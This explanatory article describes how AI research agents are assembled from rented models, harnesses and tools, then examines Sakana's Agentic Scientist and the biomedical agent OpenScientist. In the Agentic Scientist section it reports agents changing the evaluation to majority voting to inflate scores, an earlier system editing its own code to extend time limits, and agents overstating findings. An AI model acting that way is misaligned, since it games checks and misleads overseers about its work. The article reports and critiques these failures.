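# AI research agents built from third-party models and tools: assembly, dependencies, evaluation and governance

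## What a composed research agent is made of

A composed research agent is an AI system that does research tasks, such as analysing a dataset or running experiments and writing them up, and is built mainly from other organisations' models and tools. The builder, which may be a company, a laboratory or a university group, usually rents a large language model (a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and replies to text with text) from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It runs the model inside software that can execute code, connects that software to scientific databases and programs, and adds its own layer to divide up the work and check it. Several organisations then share responsibility for one system, and a change at any of them can alter its results.

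Research groups in chemistry built agents of this kind in 2023. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes Coscientist, which designs and runs chemical reactions by calling tools, and ChemCrow, which adds expert chemistry tools to a language model. The ChemCrow team also reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when they used it to grade the system's work.

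### The parts and their owners

The base model is the language model that supplies the agent's reasoning and text. On its own it only turns one piece of text into another, so it cannot open a file or start a program. The company that trained it, called the supplier, usually keeps the model closed, running it on its own servers and charging builders for each request. Some models are instead open-weight, which means anyone with the hardware can download and run them. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) counted 57 uses of closed models and 26 of open ones in the studies it reviewed. Those studies cover agents that write software, and the balance among research agents may differ.

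The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and gives the harness six jobs: turning raw output such as logs and screenshots into something the model can use, choosing what goes into each prompt, running the loop of steps, converting the model's text into real operations, storing files and history, and restraining the agent with tests, permission rules and budgets. Some builders write their own harness, while others use a ready-made coding agent, a product that combines a harness with a base model and can write and run code. In two prominent examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the model's supplier also makes the harness, though OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line version. How much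 of an agent's performance comes from the harness rather than the model is disputed.

Neither part contains much information about any one laboratory's data or methods. Domain tools fill part of that gap. They are databases, simulators, specialised models or instruments from one scientific field that the agent can call, and they often belong to third parties with no tie to the supplier or the builder. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to agents. A skill, by contrast, is a packaged set of written instructions and scripts for one kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced skills as folders that an agent can find and load when it needs them, and the company published the format as an open standard that December. Anyone can write a skill, so a builder may own some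 of an agent's skills and borrow others.

A coding agent's built-in protections may not cover third-party tools. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits, so a builder who connects an outside database has to find out what the connector can do.

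The orchestration layer is the part builders are most likely to make themselves. It divides a project among several agent runs, passes results between them and checks them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system that generated, modified and ran training code across more than 220 experiments. Of its three roles, the Researcher ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Code Fixer and the Criticizer ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The team accessed these Anthropic models through Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models, so every step depended on two outside companies. Sakana AI's pipeline goes further and uses other companies' entire coding agents as workers.

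The last component is the evaluator, which decides whether a result is good enough to keep. It can be a program that computes a score, a language model that grades the work (a model judge) or a person. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, examined 139 public code repositories as they stood on 10 June 2026. They found a programmatic evaluator in 48, a model judge in 33, a mixture in 19 and no evaluator in 39. The 39 are not all unchecked agents, because the scheme has no category for human review and some of the repositories are reading lists or libraries with nothing to evaluate.

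Builders normally design the evaluator themselves, but if it uses a third-party model as a judge, it still depends on that model's supplier. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, the Criticizer used the same model as the Code Fixer, so a blind spot in that model could affect both. Outside checks are rare. Of the nine systems that Ding and colleagues classed as closed-loop, only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

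### One task through the loop

Suppose a biologist has a file of blood-glucose readings from 40 mice, half of which received a drug, and asks a coding agent whether the drug lowered glucose. The steps below follow Bolin's account of Codex, and other coding agents work much the same way.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing a system message, a list of the available tools with descriptions, general instructions, a note on permissions, the name of the working folder and, at the end, the biologist's question. Codex on the user's machine supplies the tools and the instructions. OpenAI's server writes the system message and sets the order of these opening items, so part of what the model receives is already outside the builder's control.

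The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it would probably request a command that prints the first lines of the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next output might be a script that compares the two groups. If the script fails because a statistics package is missing, the harness adds the error message to the prompt like any other result, and the model's next request is likely to be a command that installs the package. The script runs on the second attempt and returns a difference between the groups. When the model finally produces a message with no tool call, the harness ends the task and returns control to the biologist.

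Under that stopping rule, the loop ends when the model produces an answer, without any test of whether the answer is right. Builders can add limits from outside. In its documentation for Claude Code's loop, Anthropic offers a cap on the number of turns and a cap on spending, and warns that without them an open-ended request can run for a long time. Both caps control cost, so the evaluator or the biologist still has to check that the answer is correct.

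The prompt grows with every step, and each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one request. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, part of which is encrypted so that only OpenAI can read it. The model's detailed reasoning also comes back encrypted, with a readable summary. The trace, the record a builder would want to inspect after a run, therefore has gaps. Longer prompts also cost more, and the supplier can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt is unchanged. A tool server that changes its list of tools halfway through a long run can therefore make the next request much more expensive.

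### Why builders compose, and what they give up

Cost is the plainest reason to rent a model rather than train one. Guo and colleagues report that training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight family that Meta released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, against 7.0 million for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger version scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. At an assumed price of one dollar per chip-hour, its training would cost about $31 million. Autoscience, a start-up whose agents read papers and run experiments to improve companies' machine-learning models, raised $14 million in its seed round, according to Semafor, which does not name the models behind those agents. A company of that size could not afford one such training run, and a 2024 model would be a poor substitute for what it can rent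 today.

Composing is also faster. A model with fixed parameters can adapt to a new field through instructions, examples, retrieved documents and tool descriptions, so a builder can switch fields by changing only the text and tools. The builder can also switch to a better model when a supplier releases one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that such an upgrade takes days for teams that already have good tests of their agent, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic sells the models in question and bases this estimate on its experience with customers, so the estimate is better read as an impression than as a measurement.

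A middle course is to train an open-weight model further to use tools. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) reviewed agents that search sources and write reports. It found that agents built on open-weight models can outperform those models alone, but that they trail closed systems slightly. That finding concerns search and review. The survey rates all these agents as comparatively weak at actual research.

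Builders who rely on third-party models mostly give up control. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tested coding agents on research questions, ran most of its experiments in August 2025 and warns that the default model versions behind proprietary agents may change. Someone who repeats the experiment with the same product may therefore be testing a different model. The supplier can also retire a model or refuse to sell access to it. Publishing the builder's own code only partly solves these problems. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that another team would need to reproduce a run. If a hosted model has changed since the run, a trace may be the only evidence of what happened.

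The builders of the repositories in Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin's registry include large companies (Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance), younger ones such as Sakana AI, university groups, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States and many individuals. One cluster contains autoresearch, a project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, along with other people's versions for Macs, web browsers and genealogy. A few repositories, such as codex-autoresearch and autoresearch-claude-code, include the name of a commercial coding agent in their own. The registry can't show how common each kind of builder is, because 83 of its 139 entries came from two existing lists and private use is entirely missing. The registry is itself partly the work of agents, since coding agents drafted the entries before Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin reviewed them and settled the contested ones.

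### How errors add up

Research tasks take many steps, and small error rates matter more as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance that twenty steps all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step it is about 82%, and raising it to 90% requires about 99.5% per step.

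Whole runs vary too, and the same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Two measures describe this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With independent runs and a success rate p per run:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 60% of runs has a pass@5 of about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) and a pass^5 of about 8% (0.6⁵). The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on which measure its builder reports. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency. In research, a high pass@k is useful only if a person or an evaluator can reliably pick out the correct answer, because five runs on the mouse data may give the biologist two different answers.

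Treating steps or runs as independent is only an approximation. If the mouse file records a missing reading as −999 and the agent's first script treats it as a real measurement, every later command runs on bad numbers without raising an error. Such failures cluster because one mistake carries forward. Other failures do no lasting harm. The missing statistics package, for example, added only one step. The 36% figure is based on the assumption that a single failed step ruins the task, so a harness with good tests and retries can do better.

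Separate runs share the same model, prompt and tools. If one run misinterprets the −999, the other four probably will too, so five attempts are little better than one. Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes the formulas inaccurate even when the runs on each task are independent. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is 60%, as before, but across all the tasks its pass@5 is about 92% and its pass^5 about 30%. If it instead always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four, both measures equal 60% for any number of runs. A tester therefore can't calculate either measure from the average success rate alone, and has to run each task several times and count the successes.

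## The Agentic Scientist: a research pipeline that runs other companies' coding agents

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, has built three systems meant to take a computational research project from an idea to a finished paper. The newest, the Agentic Scientist (October 2026), is an orchestration layer with no base model or coding agent of its own. It relies on products such as Claude Code and Codex to propose the experiments, write the code and draft the text. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail, including the wording of the prompts. All five authors did the work at Sakana, so the reported results come from the company that built the system.

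### Two earlier versions

Sakana announced the first AI Scientist in 2024. People prepared a code template for one research topic, and the system edited it with Aider, an open-source coding assistant. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes four stages in a fixed order: generating ideas, running experiments, analysing the results and writing the manuscript. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper and submitted none of the papers for peer review. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent evaluation, found weak novelty checks, failed experiments and poorly supported manuscripts. It also pointed out that the system's most favourable reviewers had relied on Sakana's information without running the system themselves.

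Version 2 followed in 2025 and needed no template. It used AIDE, a tree-search method in which the agent tries several variants of a program, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. One of its manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana AI had the organisers' permission for the experiment and withdrew the paper after it was accepted, as it had decided to do beforehand. AcademicJobs, a careers site, gives the reviewers' scores as 6, 7 and 6 and describes the paper as a report of negative results on a technique for helping neural networks generalise.

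The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls this the first fully AI-written paper to clear formal academic review. One of the system's authors belongs to the institute. Autoscience made a similar claim for its own system, Carl, in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, March 2026), which describes the AI Scientist, acknowledges that workshops set a substantially lower bar than the main conferences, though not a trivial one. The system could do research only in computer science, according to the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026).

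According to Lange and colleagues, neither version checked closely whether the code carried out the idea it was meant to test, so an experiment could be weak, or a result could hold only for one particular test. Most of what is new in the third system addresses this problem.

### The task and its two evaluators

A project begins with a task specification, which has up to four parts. An initial program provides a working baseline. A search evaluator checks whether each new version is correct and scores it. An optional final evaluator tests only the version that the search selects. A machine-readable file specifies the form a candidate program must take and how the evaluators will run it.

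Agents receive the search score after every attempt, so they can end up tuning a program to that test. The final evaluator is meant to catch this. In one study, the agents improved a procedure for training an open-weight language model on mathematics problems. In the best run, accuracy on the problems used during the search rose from about 52.7% to 71.9%. Sakana then retrained the selected programs and tested them on problems not used in the search. The best program reached 68.0%, against 47.8% for the initial one, so the gain held up on new problems. However, it was less dependable than the average suggests, because some of the selected settings occasionally made the repeated training break down.

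A researcher can write the specification by hand or give a short brief to a group of drafting agents. One agent designs the experiment, another reviews the design, and a third writes the programs. The harness tests that the programs run, then a model judge checks that they fit the scientific aim and that the two evaluators use separate data. Lange and colleagues report that drafting works for simple tasks such as packing circles but may fail on larger ones. They prepared the five tasks in their main comparison by hand, so in practice a person still decides what counts as a good result.

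### The contract between two agents

Once the task is ready, several workers search in parallel. Each takes one research cycle at a time from a shared queue until the budget runs out, and each keeps its own folder and best program so far. At the start of a cycle, a worker loads a shared memory of earlier ideas, results and failures, and short conclusions from the other workers. It adds its own at the end, and workers exchange nothing in between. The system can archive and clear the memory at intervals, keeping only the best program, so that a long history doesn't influence every new idea.

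Each cycle runs two agents in turn. The ideation agent can read the files but not change them, and its prompt forbids it to run code, install packages or try anything out. It must produce a structured record, which Lange and colleagues call a contract, with a title, a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a rubric. The rubric needs at least one criterion about a measured result and at least one about the implementation. The harness rejects any contract with missing fields. The contract is somewhat like the preregistration of a clinical trial, since it records the aim before any result exists.

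The execution agent then carries out the plan. It copies the worker's best program into a new numbered folder, edits the copy, runs the evaluator and checks its work against the rubric, noting evidence for each criterion. It may call the evaluator only a set number of times, including failed runs, and its prompt forbids any other experiments. The attempt ends when every criterion is met or no evaluator calls remain.

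Two separate rules decide what happens to the outcome:

- The contract is complete if every criterion in the rubric passes.
- The new program replaces the worker's best program if it is correct and its score is strictly higher.

The two rules are independent. The system records a negative result when a faithful test of a bad idea completes its contract but leaves the best program unchanged. A program that scores higher but fails its rubric can still become the starting point for later cycles, even though it didn't do what the hypothesis described.

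The rubric check also has limited independence, because the execution agent applies it to its own work. The results depend heavily on the rubric's wording too. In one experiment, the agents had to train a network to recognise handwritten digits with Error Diffusion, a learning rule that avoids backpropagation, the standard training method. With a loose rubric that did not explicitly ban backpropagation, the best program reached 96.9% accuracy but did not implement Error Diffusion. With an explicit ban, the best program implemented it correctly and reached 97.6%. A stricter rubric, which also specified how the error signal had to travel, pushed the search toward a narrower version of the method and gave 97.1%. These are single best values, so the small differences in accuracy mean little. The loose rubric's failure is more informative, because that program looked like a success by accuracy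 alone.

A rubric also can't catch a violation that nobody thought to list. In the mathematics study, Sakana ran the system three times with Pi, an open-source coding agent, and in two runs the agent changed how the model took the test. The baseline gave one answer per problem, but the altered programs generated several and took a majority vote, which raises accuracy without improving the training. The prompt called for a better training algorithm but didn't require the test procedure to stay the same. Neither the evaluator nor the rubric flagged the change, and the researchers found it only when they checked the programs by hand. Version 1 had similarly edited its own code to extend its time limits.

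### From a score to a paper

When the search ends, the system selects the best correct program from all the workers. An agent compares this program with the initial one and proposes baselines (simpler methods to test it against) and ablations (versions with one new component removed). Another agent discards proposals that are irrelevant, impractical or change more than one thing. The remaining baselines and ablations run under the same evaluator, several times with different random seeds if necessary. Further analyses examine how the selected program behaves, and automatic checks reject any that would retrain or alter it.

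This stage can weaken a result as well as support it. In another study the agents, running on Claude Code with Opus 5, designed an optimisation method that added small neural networks to CMA-ES, an established algorithm. On a simulated four-legged robot it scored 1.191 on a scale where CMA-ES scores 1. When the agents switched off only the learned networks, the method still scored 1.107, so 56% of the improvement (0.107 out of 0.191) did not come from the learned networks. The reduced version took longer but finished with a better robot controller. The generated paper presented this breakdown as its main finding.

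The writer agent turns the evidence into a manuscript and produces a claim-to-source map, which links each claim to the file behind it. Automatic checks confirm that the links work, that the document compiles and that it fits the page limit. In every round of revision, an audit agent also checks a read-only copy of the files for overstated conclusions and numbers that contradict the data. Any failure goes back to the writer agent. The map makes a paper much easier to check, but it can only show where a number came from. In the runs with majority voting, for example, it would have linked the inflated accuracy to a genuine results file.

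To find references, an agent writes search queries, and a script retrieves the matching entries from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The writer may cite only what the script has found. This should prevent invented references, though a real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. The script ranks its results by citation count, so it is likely to miss obscure sources.

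### One study in detail: Doc-to-LoRA

The clearest example of the system working on its own is a study of Doc-to-LoRA, a method that lets a language model answer questions about a document that is not in its prompt. Charakorn, who co-wrote *The Agentic Scientist*, had published the method with others earlier in 2026. A separate network, the hypernetwork, reads the document and produces a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that modifies the language model. A long document has to be cut into chunks. The hypernetwork produces a LoRA for each chunk, and the standard method joins these into one larger LoRA, where facts from different chunks can interfere with each other.

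The researchers chose a test that exposes this problem. Each document contains one to four planted sentences, each of which assigns a four-digit number to a name, and the question asks for one of the numbers. The documents come in five lengths, from 128 to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). The score is the average share of exactly correct answers over the five lengths:

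- score = (EM₁₂₈ + EM₈₁₉₂ + EM₁₆₃₈₄ + EM₃₂₇₆₈ + EM₆₅₅₃₆) / 5

Here EM is the accuracy at each length. The agents started with the source text of the Doc-to-LoRA paper and its public code. They could change the hypernetwork's architecture and how it learned, but not the language model (Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google), the document generator or the evaluation scripts. Training had to finish within three hours on one GPU.

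Sakana gave the system 40 research cycles. In the run with Claude Code and Opus 5, the generated paper grouped the attempts by type of change and reported the best accuracy for each type.

| Change to Doc-to-LoRA | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Redesigned output of the hypernetwork | 32% |
| Additional training objectives | 46% |
| Better merging of the LoRAs, without using the question | 51.7% |
| Merging that uses the question | 90.8% |
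| The same, with each LoRA built around the most relevant passage | 93% |
| The same, with chunks cut so that each planted sentence stays whole | 98.0% |

The decisive change compares the question with every chunk before the LoRAs are merged. For each token of the question q, the program finds the most similar token in the chunk c, and it averages these similarities:

- match(q, c) = (1/|q|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, cⱼ)

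cos(qᵢ, cⱼ) measures how closely the model's internal representations of two tokens point in the same direction. The LoRA from the best-matching chunk dominates the merged result. The method adds no trainable weights and does not change the training objective. The generated paper concluded from this that the hypernetwork had been storing the facts well enough, and that the difficulty was choosing which chunk to use.

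That diagnosis fits the numbers, but the methods in the table didn't all use the same information. The three kinds of change that stayed at or below 51.7% all merged the LoRAs without using the question. Once several facts share one merged LoRA, knowing which fact the user wants is a large advantage, so much of the jump to 90.8% comes from that information. Doc-to-LoRA is attractive because it processes a document once, before any question arrives, but the new version has to repeat some of that work for each question. The generated paper doesn't measure the delay this causes.

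Each figure is also the best of several configurations, and the system seems to have trained most of them only once. Some runs collapsed to zero accuracy, including some of the same kind as the winner. The difference of 46 percentage points is large enough that repeated runs would probably still show a gap, but its exact size might change.

The most important limit, which Lange and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result comes from a synthetic retrieval task. They say further work must establish whether it carries over to other tasks. Real documents rarely contain a single sentence that repeats the key words of the question and gives a four-digit answer. The outcome also depended on the agents used. A run with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to a perfect score too, but one with Pi and DeepSeek V4 Pro never reached 50%.

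### The paper at ALIFE 2026

Only one paper from the project has gone through outside peer review, and people were closely involved in it from start to finish. Sakana's researchers used a development version of the system to extend Error Diffusion and submitted the result to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a talk. The paper is about whether a network can learn well under Dale's principle, a rule from biology. In the paper's version, each connection either excites or inhibits the next neuron and keeps that role throughout training.

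The researchers chose the topic, the baseline, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. The system worked out how to extend Error Diffusion from two categories to ten and found several adjustments that made training more stable. The resulting network reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A related method that ignores Dale's principle reached 97.6% and 69.1%. The researchers then moved the best version to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They set up simulated robots and a video game as test environments and added a new constraint to the rubric. The agents then adapted the method.

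Before submission, the researchers checked that the code tested the stated hypotheses and that the tables matched the code's output. They added statistical tests and corrected overstated claims. For example, they changed the draft's claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" standard training to "performs on par with". They also checked every reference, removed several that did not support the text, and added important missing ones, including the original description of Error Diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. They redrew two of the three panels in the main diagram to correct errors.

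In all, they inserted 664 words and deleted 405 before submission, or 17.5% and 10.7% of the draft's length. These percentages are a poor measure of how much the corrections mattered, because replacing "significantly exceeds" takes only a few words but changes the claimed result from a win to a tie.

The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept. The first found the methods and results sound. The second wanted clearer notation and wondered whether the paper belonged at a neural networks conference instead. The third asked for more intuition about how the method works. After acceptance the researchers made even larger changes, adding text equal to 32.8% of the submitted length and deleting 15.6%. Lange and colleagues describe these changes as clarifications that left the evidence intact, but the final version includes new reinforcement-learning results that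 comply with Dale's principle, which are more than a clarification.

The acceptance shows that researchers can use the system to help produce a publishable paper. It isn't evidence that the system can do research unaided, and Lange and colleagues don't claim it is. People chose the question and corrected the manuscript before the reviewers judged it, and the uncorrected draft might have fared worse. The case also doesn't show how much the system helped, because nobody tried the same project without it.

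### The automated reviewer

Human reviewers could not have assessed every paper the system generated, so for most of them Sakana relied on an automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues had developed for the AI Scientist. It runs on the 16 April 2025 snapshot of OpenAI's o4-mini. The model reviews the text of each paper in five separate calls, following guidelines modelled on those of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and using one fixed example of a paper with its review. In a sixth call, it acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reports at a conference, and combines the five reviews into one with an overall score from 1 to 10.

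Lu and colleagues validated this reviewer by comparing its verdicts with acceptance decisions for papers submitted to ICLR, including some from 2025 that were too recent to be in the model's training data. Without recent papers, a model could do well by remembering which ones had been accepted. Still, the test measures agreement with conference decisions, and conferences accept papers that later turn out to be wrong. Most of the submissions were also presumably written by people, whose mistakes may differ from an agent's.

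The reviewer received only the text extracted from each paper, so it could not check the code or the logs. Lange and colleagues cite an audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) of two open-source research agents, which found flaws such as choosing results after seeing the test scores and using synthetic data without disclosing it. A language model detected these flaws far more reliably when it had the logs and code than when it had the paper alone. The automated reviewer gave the Doc-to-LoRA paper a 6 and a weak accept. It noticed the synthetic benchmark, the single training runs and the missing figures on delay, all of which a careful reader could find in the text.

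Across 70 research projects in Sakana's comparison of models and coding agents, papers on better-performing programs tended to get higher review scores. The correlation was 0.44, so performance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings (r² = 0.19). In a task on learned optimisers there was hardly any relationship, and the highest-rated paper described a method that stayed near chance on the final image test. A paper can deserve a good review for honestly reporting a failure, so a high score doesn't mean that the method works.

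A different judge can also reverse a ranking. Sakana tested this with AutoIllustrate, its tool for drawing the diagrams in generated papers. With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, the Claude-based version of AutoIllustrate scored 37.5, and a version of a competing tool, PaperBanana, came last with 18.3. With Gemini 3.1 Pro judging the same diagrams, that version of PaperBanana came first with 56.5, ahead of AutoIllustrate at 50.0. Gemini missed small defects, such as arrows that led nowhere, that Astra counted as serious errors. Reviewing papers is a different task from judging diagrams, but the paper reviewer sends all six of its calls to the same model, so it can't reveal this kind of disagreement between models.

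A reviewer may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the paper. *The Little Scientist* (2026) makes this criticism of the first two AI Scientists. In the third, the risk probably varies with the coding agent, because the reviewer, o4-mini, may have more in common with the OpenAI models behind Codex than with Claude. Lange and colleagues propose using reviewers from several model families and independently repeating the experiments behind each claim.

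## OpenScientist: a biomedical agent built on Claude Code

Sakana's pipeline works on problems where a program can score each attempt with little compute, which is rarely possible in biomedical research. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that each test of a biomedical hypothesis is slow, costly and only partly informative. An agent in this field can analyse data quickly but may still depend on a laboratory for the experiment, which is the hardest part.

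OpenScientist is an open-source agent for biomedical analyses, built by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and other institutions. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues described it in a medRxiv preprint, *OpenScientist*, in March 2026 and in a peer-reviewed version, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, in Nature Medicine that November. Its coding agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, and its collection of scientific skills is published by a company called K-Dense. The system has no language model of its own, and every run in the preprint used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the base model. The builders added the loop that organises an investigation and the record that carries findings from one round to the next.

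### From a question to a report

In one case study, a scientist asked the agent how a neuron's machinery for maintaining and disposing of proteins changes when tangles of the protein tau appear inside it, as they do in Alzheimer's disease. The scientist particularly wanted to know what happens to the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. The agent also received a published file of gene activity in single neurons, with and without tangles, from eight donors.

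A run lasts ten rounds unless the user asks for more. In each round the agent rereads the question and its earlier findings, writes and runs Python code, searches PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), reads relevant abstracts and saves its updated findings in a structured file. An optional mode lets the user comment between rounds. After the last round the agent turns the file into a report and may suggest follow-up experiments.

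In the tau study, the agent listed genes involved in protein disposal and found that several parts of the pump that acidifies lysosomes were more active in neurons with tangles. It searched the literature on the pump and looked at more genes over several rounds. It concluded that the problem was reduced activity of other lysosomal channels and called this a "fundamental discovery".

A domain expert recalculated the changes in gene activity, and the results closely matched the agent's figures (a correlation of 0.983). This confirms the agent's arithmetic but doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is right. For TMEM175, one of the channel genes in that mechanism, activity fell by about 1.2% (a log₂ fold change of −0.018). A change this small can be statistically significant when a file contains many cells, but cells from the same person resemble each other, and the agent's main tests ignored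 this. The agent noticed the problem and compared donors, but didn't suggest a better statistical model.

Gene activity doesn't measure acidity either. A more active pump and fewer channels leaking acid would, on their own, make a lysosome more acidic, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. To find out, someone would have to measure acidity in neurons with tangles.

### The survival model

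The team ran OpenScientist 93 times during development, and 66 of the successful runs included a dataset. These 66 runs covered 29 topics, of which the preprint includes seven, four of them in detail. The team chose mainly cases where users had stayed engaged and experts had finished their evaluation, so the success rate among the seven can't be generalized to all 29.

In the most thoroughly tested case, the agent built a model that predicts survival from blood proteins. The data came from the Biomarkers of Aging challenge, an open competition, and covered 500 people aged 18 to 99. The dataset included two panels of proteins, linked to the nervous system and to inflammation, along with age, sex and time to death. The prompt required the agent to train the model on half of the people, test it on the other half, and compare it with a model that used only age and sex, but let the agent choose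 the statistical method.

The score was the concordance index, or c-index. It considers every pair of people for whom the data show who died first, and counts how often the model gave that person the higher risk:

- c-index = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all comparable pairs

Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The full model scored 0.796, compared with 0.615 for age and sex alone. In five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the people and tests on the rest in rotation, the scores were 0.811 and 0.610. The full model also scored higher in all of 100 further random splits, by an average of 0.200. A simpler score based on nine markers still reached 0.740.

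These checks make a lucky split an unlikely explanation, but they all reuse the same 500 people. The agent also had the test half in its files while it worked, so it could have tuned its model to the test. Sakana's pipeline limits this risk with a separate final evaluator. If ten equally good models had independent test scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would overstate that model's performance by about 0.03 on average. An error of that size can't explain a gap of 0.181, but it could change a model's place in a close ranking.

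Roberts and colleagues ranked the model third by c-index against published models on the same data, and an expert reviewer judged it comparable with the competition's top entries. However, its score came from the internal split, and according to the preprint, the model had not been run on the competition's own holdout set. Kejun Ying, who led the paper on the competition, is also one of OpenScientist's authors.

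The journal version reports the stronger test, in which the survival model predicted survival in a hidden evaluation cohort. Because the cohort was hidden, the model could not have been tuned to the test data. The figure of 0.796 comes from the earlier internal test, not from the hidden cohort.

The size of the proteins' contribution is less certain. Age is normally a strong predictor of death, so 0.615 is a surprisingly weak baseline for a sample aged 18 to 99, and it makes any model compared with it look better. The agent's biological explanations were less reliable than its predictions. It overstated the importance of one protein, CNTN2, and was too confident about links between immune signalling and ageing. It found a relevant paper that the manual review had missed, but missed important work that PubMed had not indexed. A protein can predict death without causing it, so these results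 don't show that changing a protein's level would help anyone live longer.

### Agreement with human analysts

SEABIRD, a study of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, allowed a direct comparison between the agent and human analysts. The agent received data on 325 participants and the study's grant application, and was told to carry out the analysis planned in the application. The main question was which blood marker best identifies people whose brain scans show deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. The agent chose %pTau217, the share of tau in the blood with a chemical modification at position 217. Human analysts using different software had reached the same answer, with almost identical accuracy figures. Randall Bateman, who has presented results from SEABIRD, also co-wrote the preprint.

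The agreement came after ten runs and repeated corrections. In early runs the agent read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people with no scan as having no amyloid. It also counted duplicate records as separate people, took its threshold for a positive scan from the literature instead of the study plan, and sometimes left out sample sizes or confidence intervals. The researchers removed the duplicates and wrote the missing rules into the prompt, including the study's threshold of 18.41 on the amyloid scale. They then checked every script in the final run against its reported results and found no mismatches. The case shows that the agent can carry out a known analysis when experts can recognise a wrong answer. On a new question, they might not notice a similar error.

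The fifth case, new in the journal version, avoids much of this difficulty. Roberts and colleagues fixed a plan in advance and used blinding to compare the agent's analysis of protein data with an independent human analysis. The two analyses agreed. This agreement is better evidence of reliability than a match reached by rewriting the prompt, but it is still only one comparison.

### The myeloma hypotheses

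Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a type of white blood cell, and develops through two precursor stages. OpenScientist analyzed gene activity in 99 samples and proposed that the disease advances when cells lose their normal response to misfolded proteins. The researchers then had it test four hypotheses from that run on 162 samples from the Mayo Clinic. They also gave it a copy of the Mayo data in which they had secretly shuffled the disease stages.

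On the real data, the agent rejected its own hypothesis that the decisive change comes between the two precursor stages, and it supported its other three hypotheses. The evidence for the misfolded-protein hypothesis was statistically significant but weak. Two genes in the response to misfolded proteins had correlations of −0.216 and −0.253, which account for about 5% and 6% of the variation.

In the shuffled copy of the data, the agent found 582 genes that differed between stages, against 6,653 in the genuine data, and 40% of the comparisons between stages had more than 50 such genes. When there is no real signal, a sound correction for multiple testing should leave most comparisons with no hits. The shuffle may have left some structure by chance, or the agent's statistics may have been too lenient. Roberts and colleagues describe the control as a clean rejection in their results section,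 but concede in the discussion that some hypotheses kept statistical support. The journal version refers to an attenuated signal in randomised controls, which fits the discussion better than the results section.

The rejected hypothesis raises a similar problem. The researchers treated the larger change, between healthy cells and the first precursor stage, as a genuine biological insight, partly because it appeared in both datasets. But a pattern that remains after shuffling isn't extra evidence of a biological effect. It may instead reflect something like the number of samples at each stage. Even a perfect control would show only that certain genes change as myeloma advances. To find out whether the failing response drives the disease, researchers would have to interfere with it in living cells.

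### Did minutes replace months?

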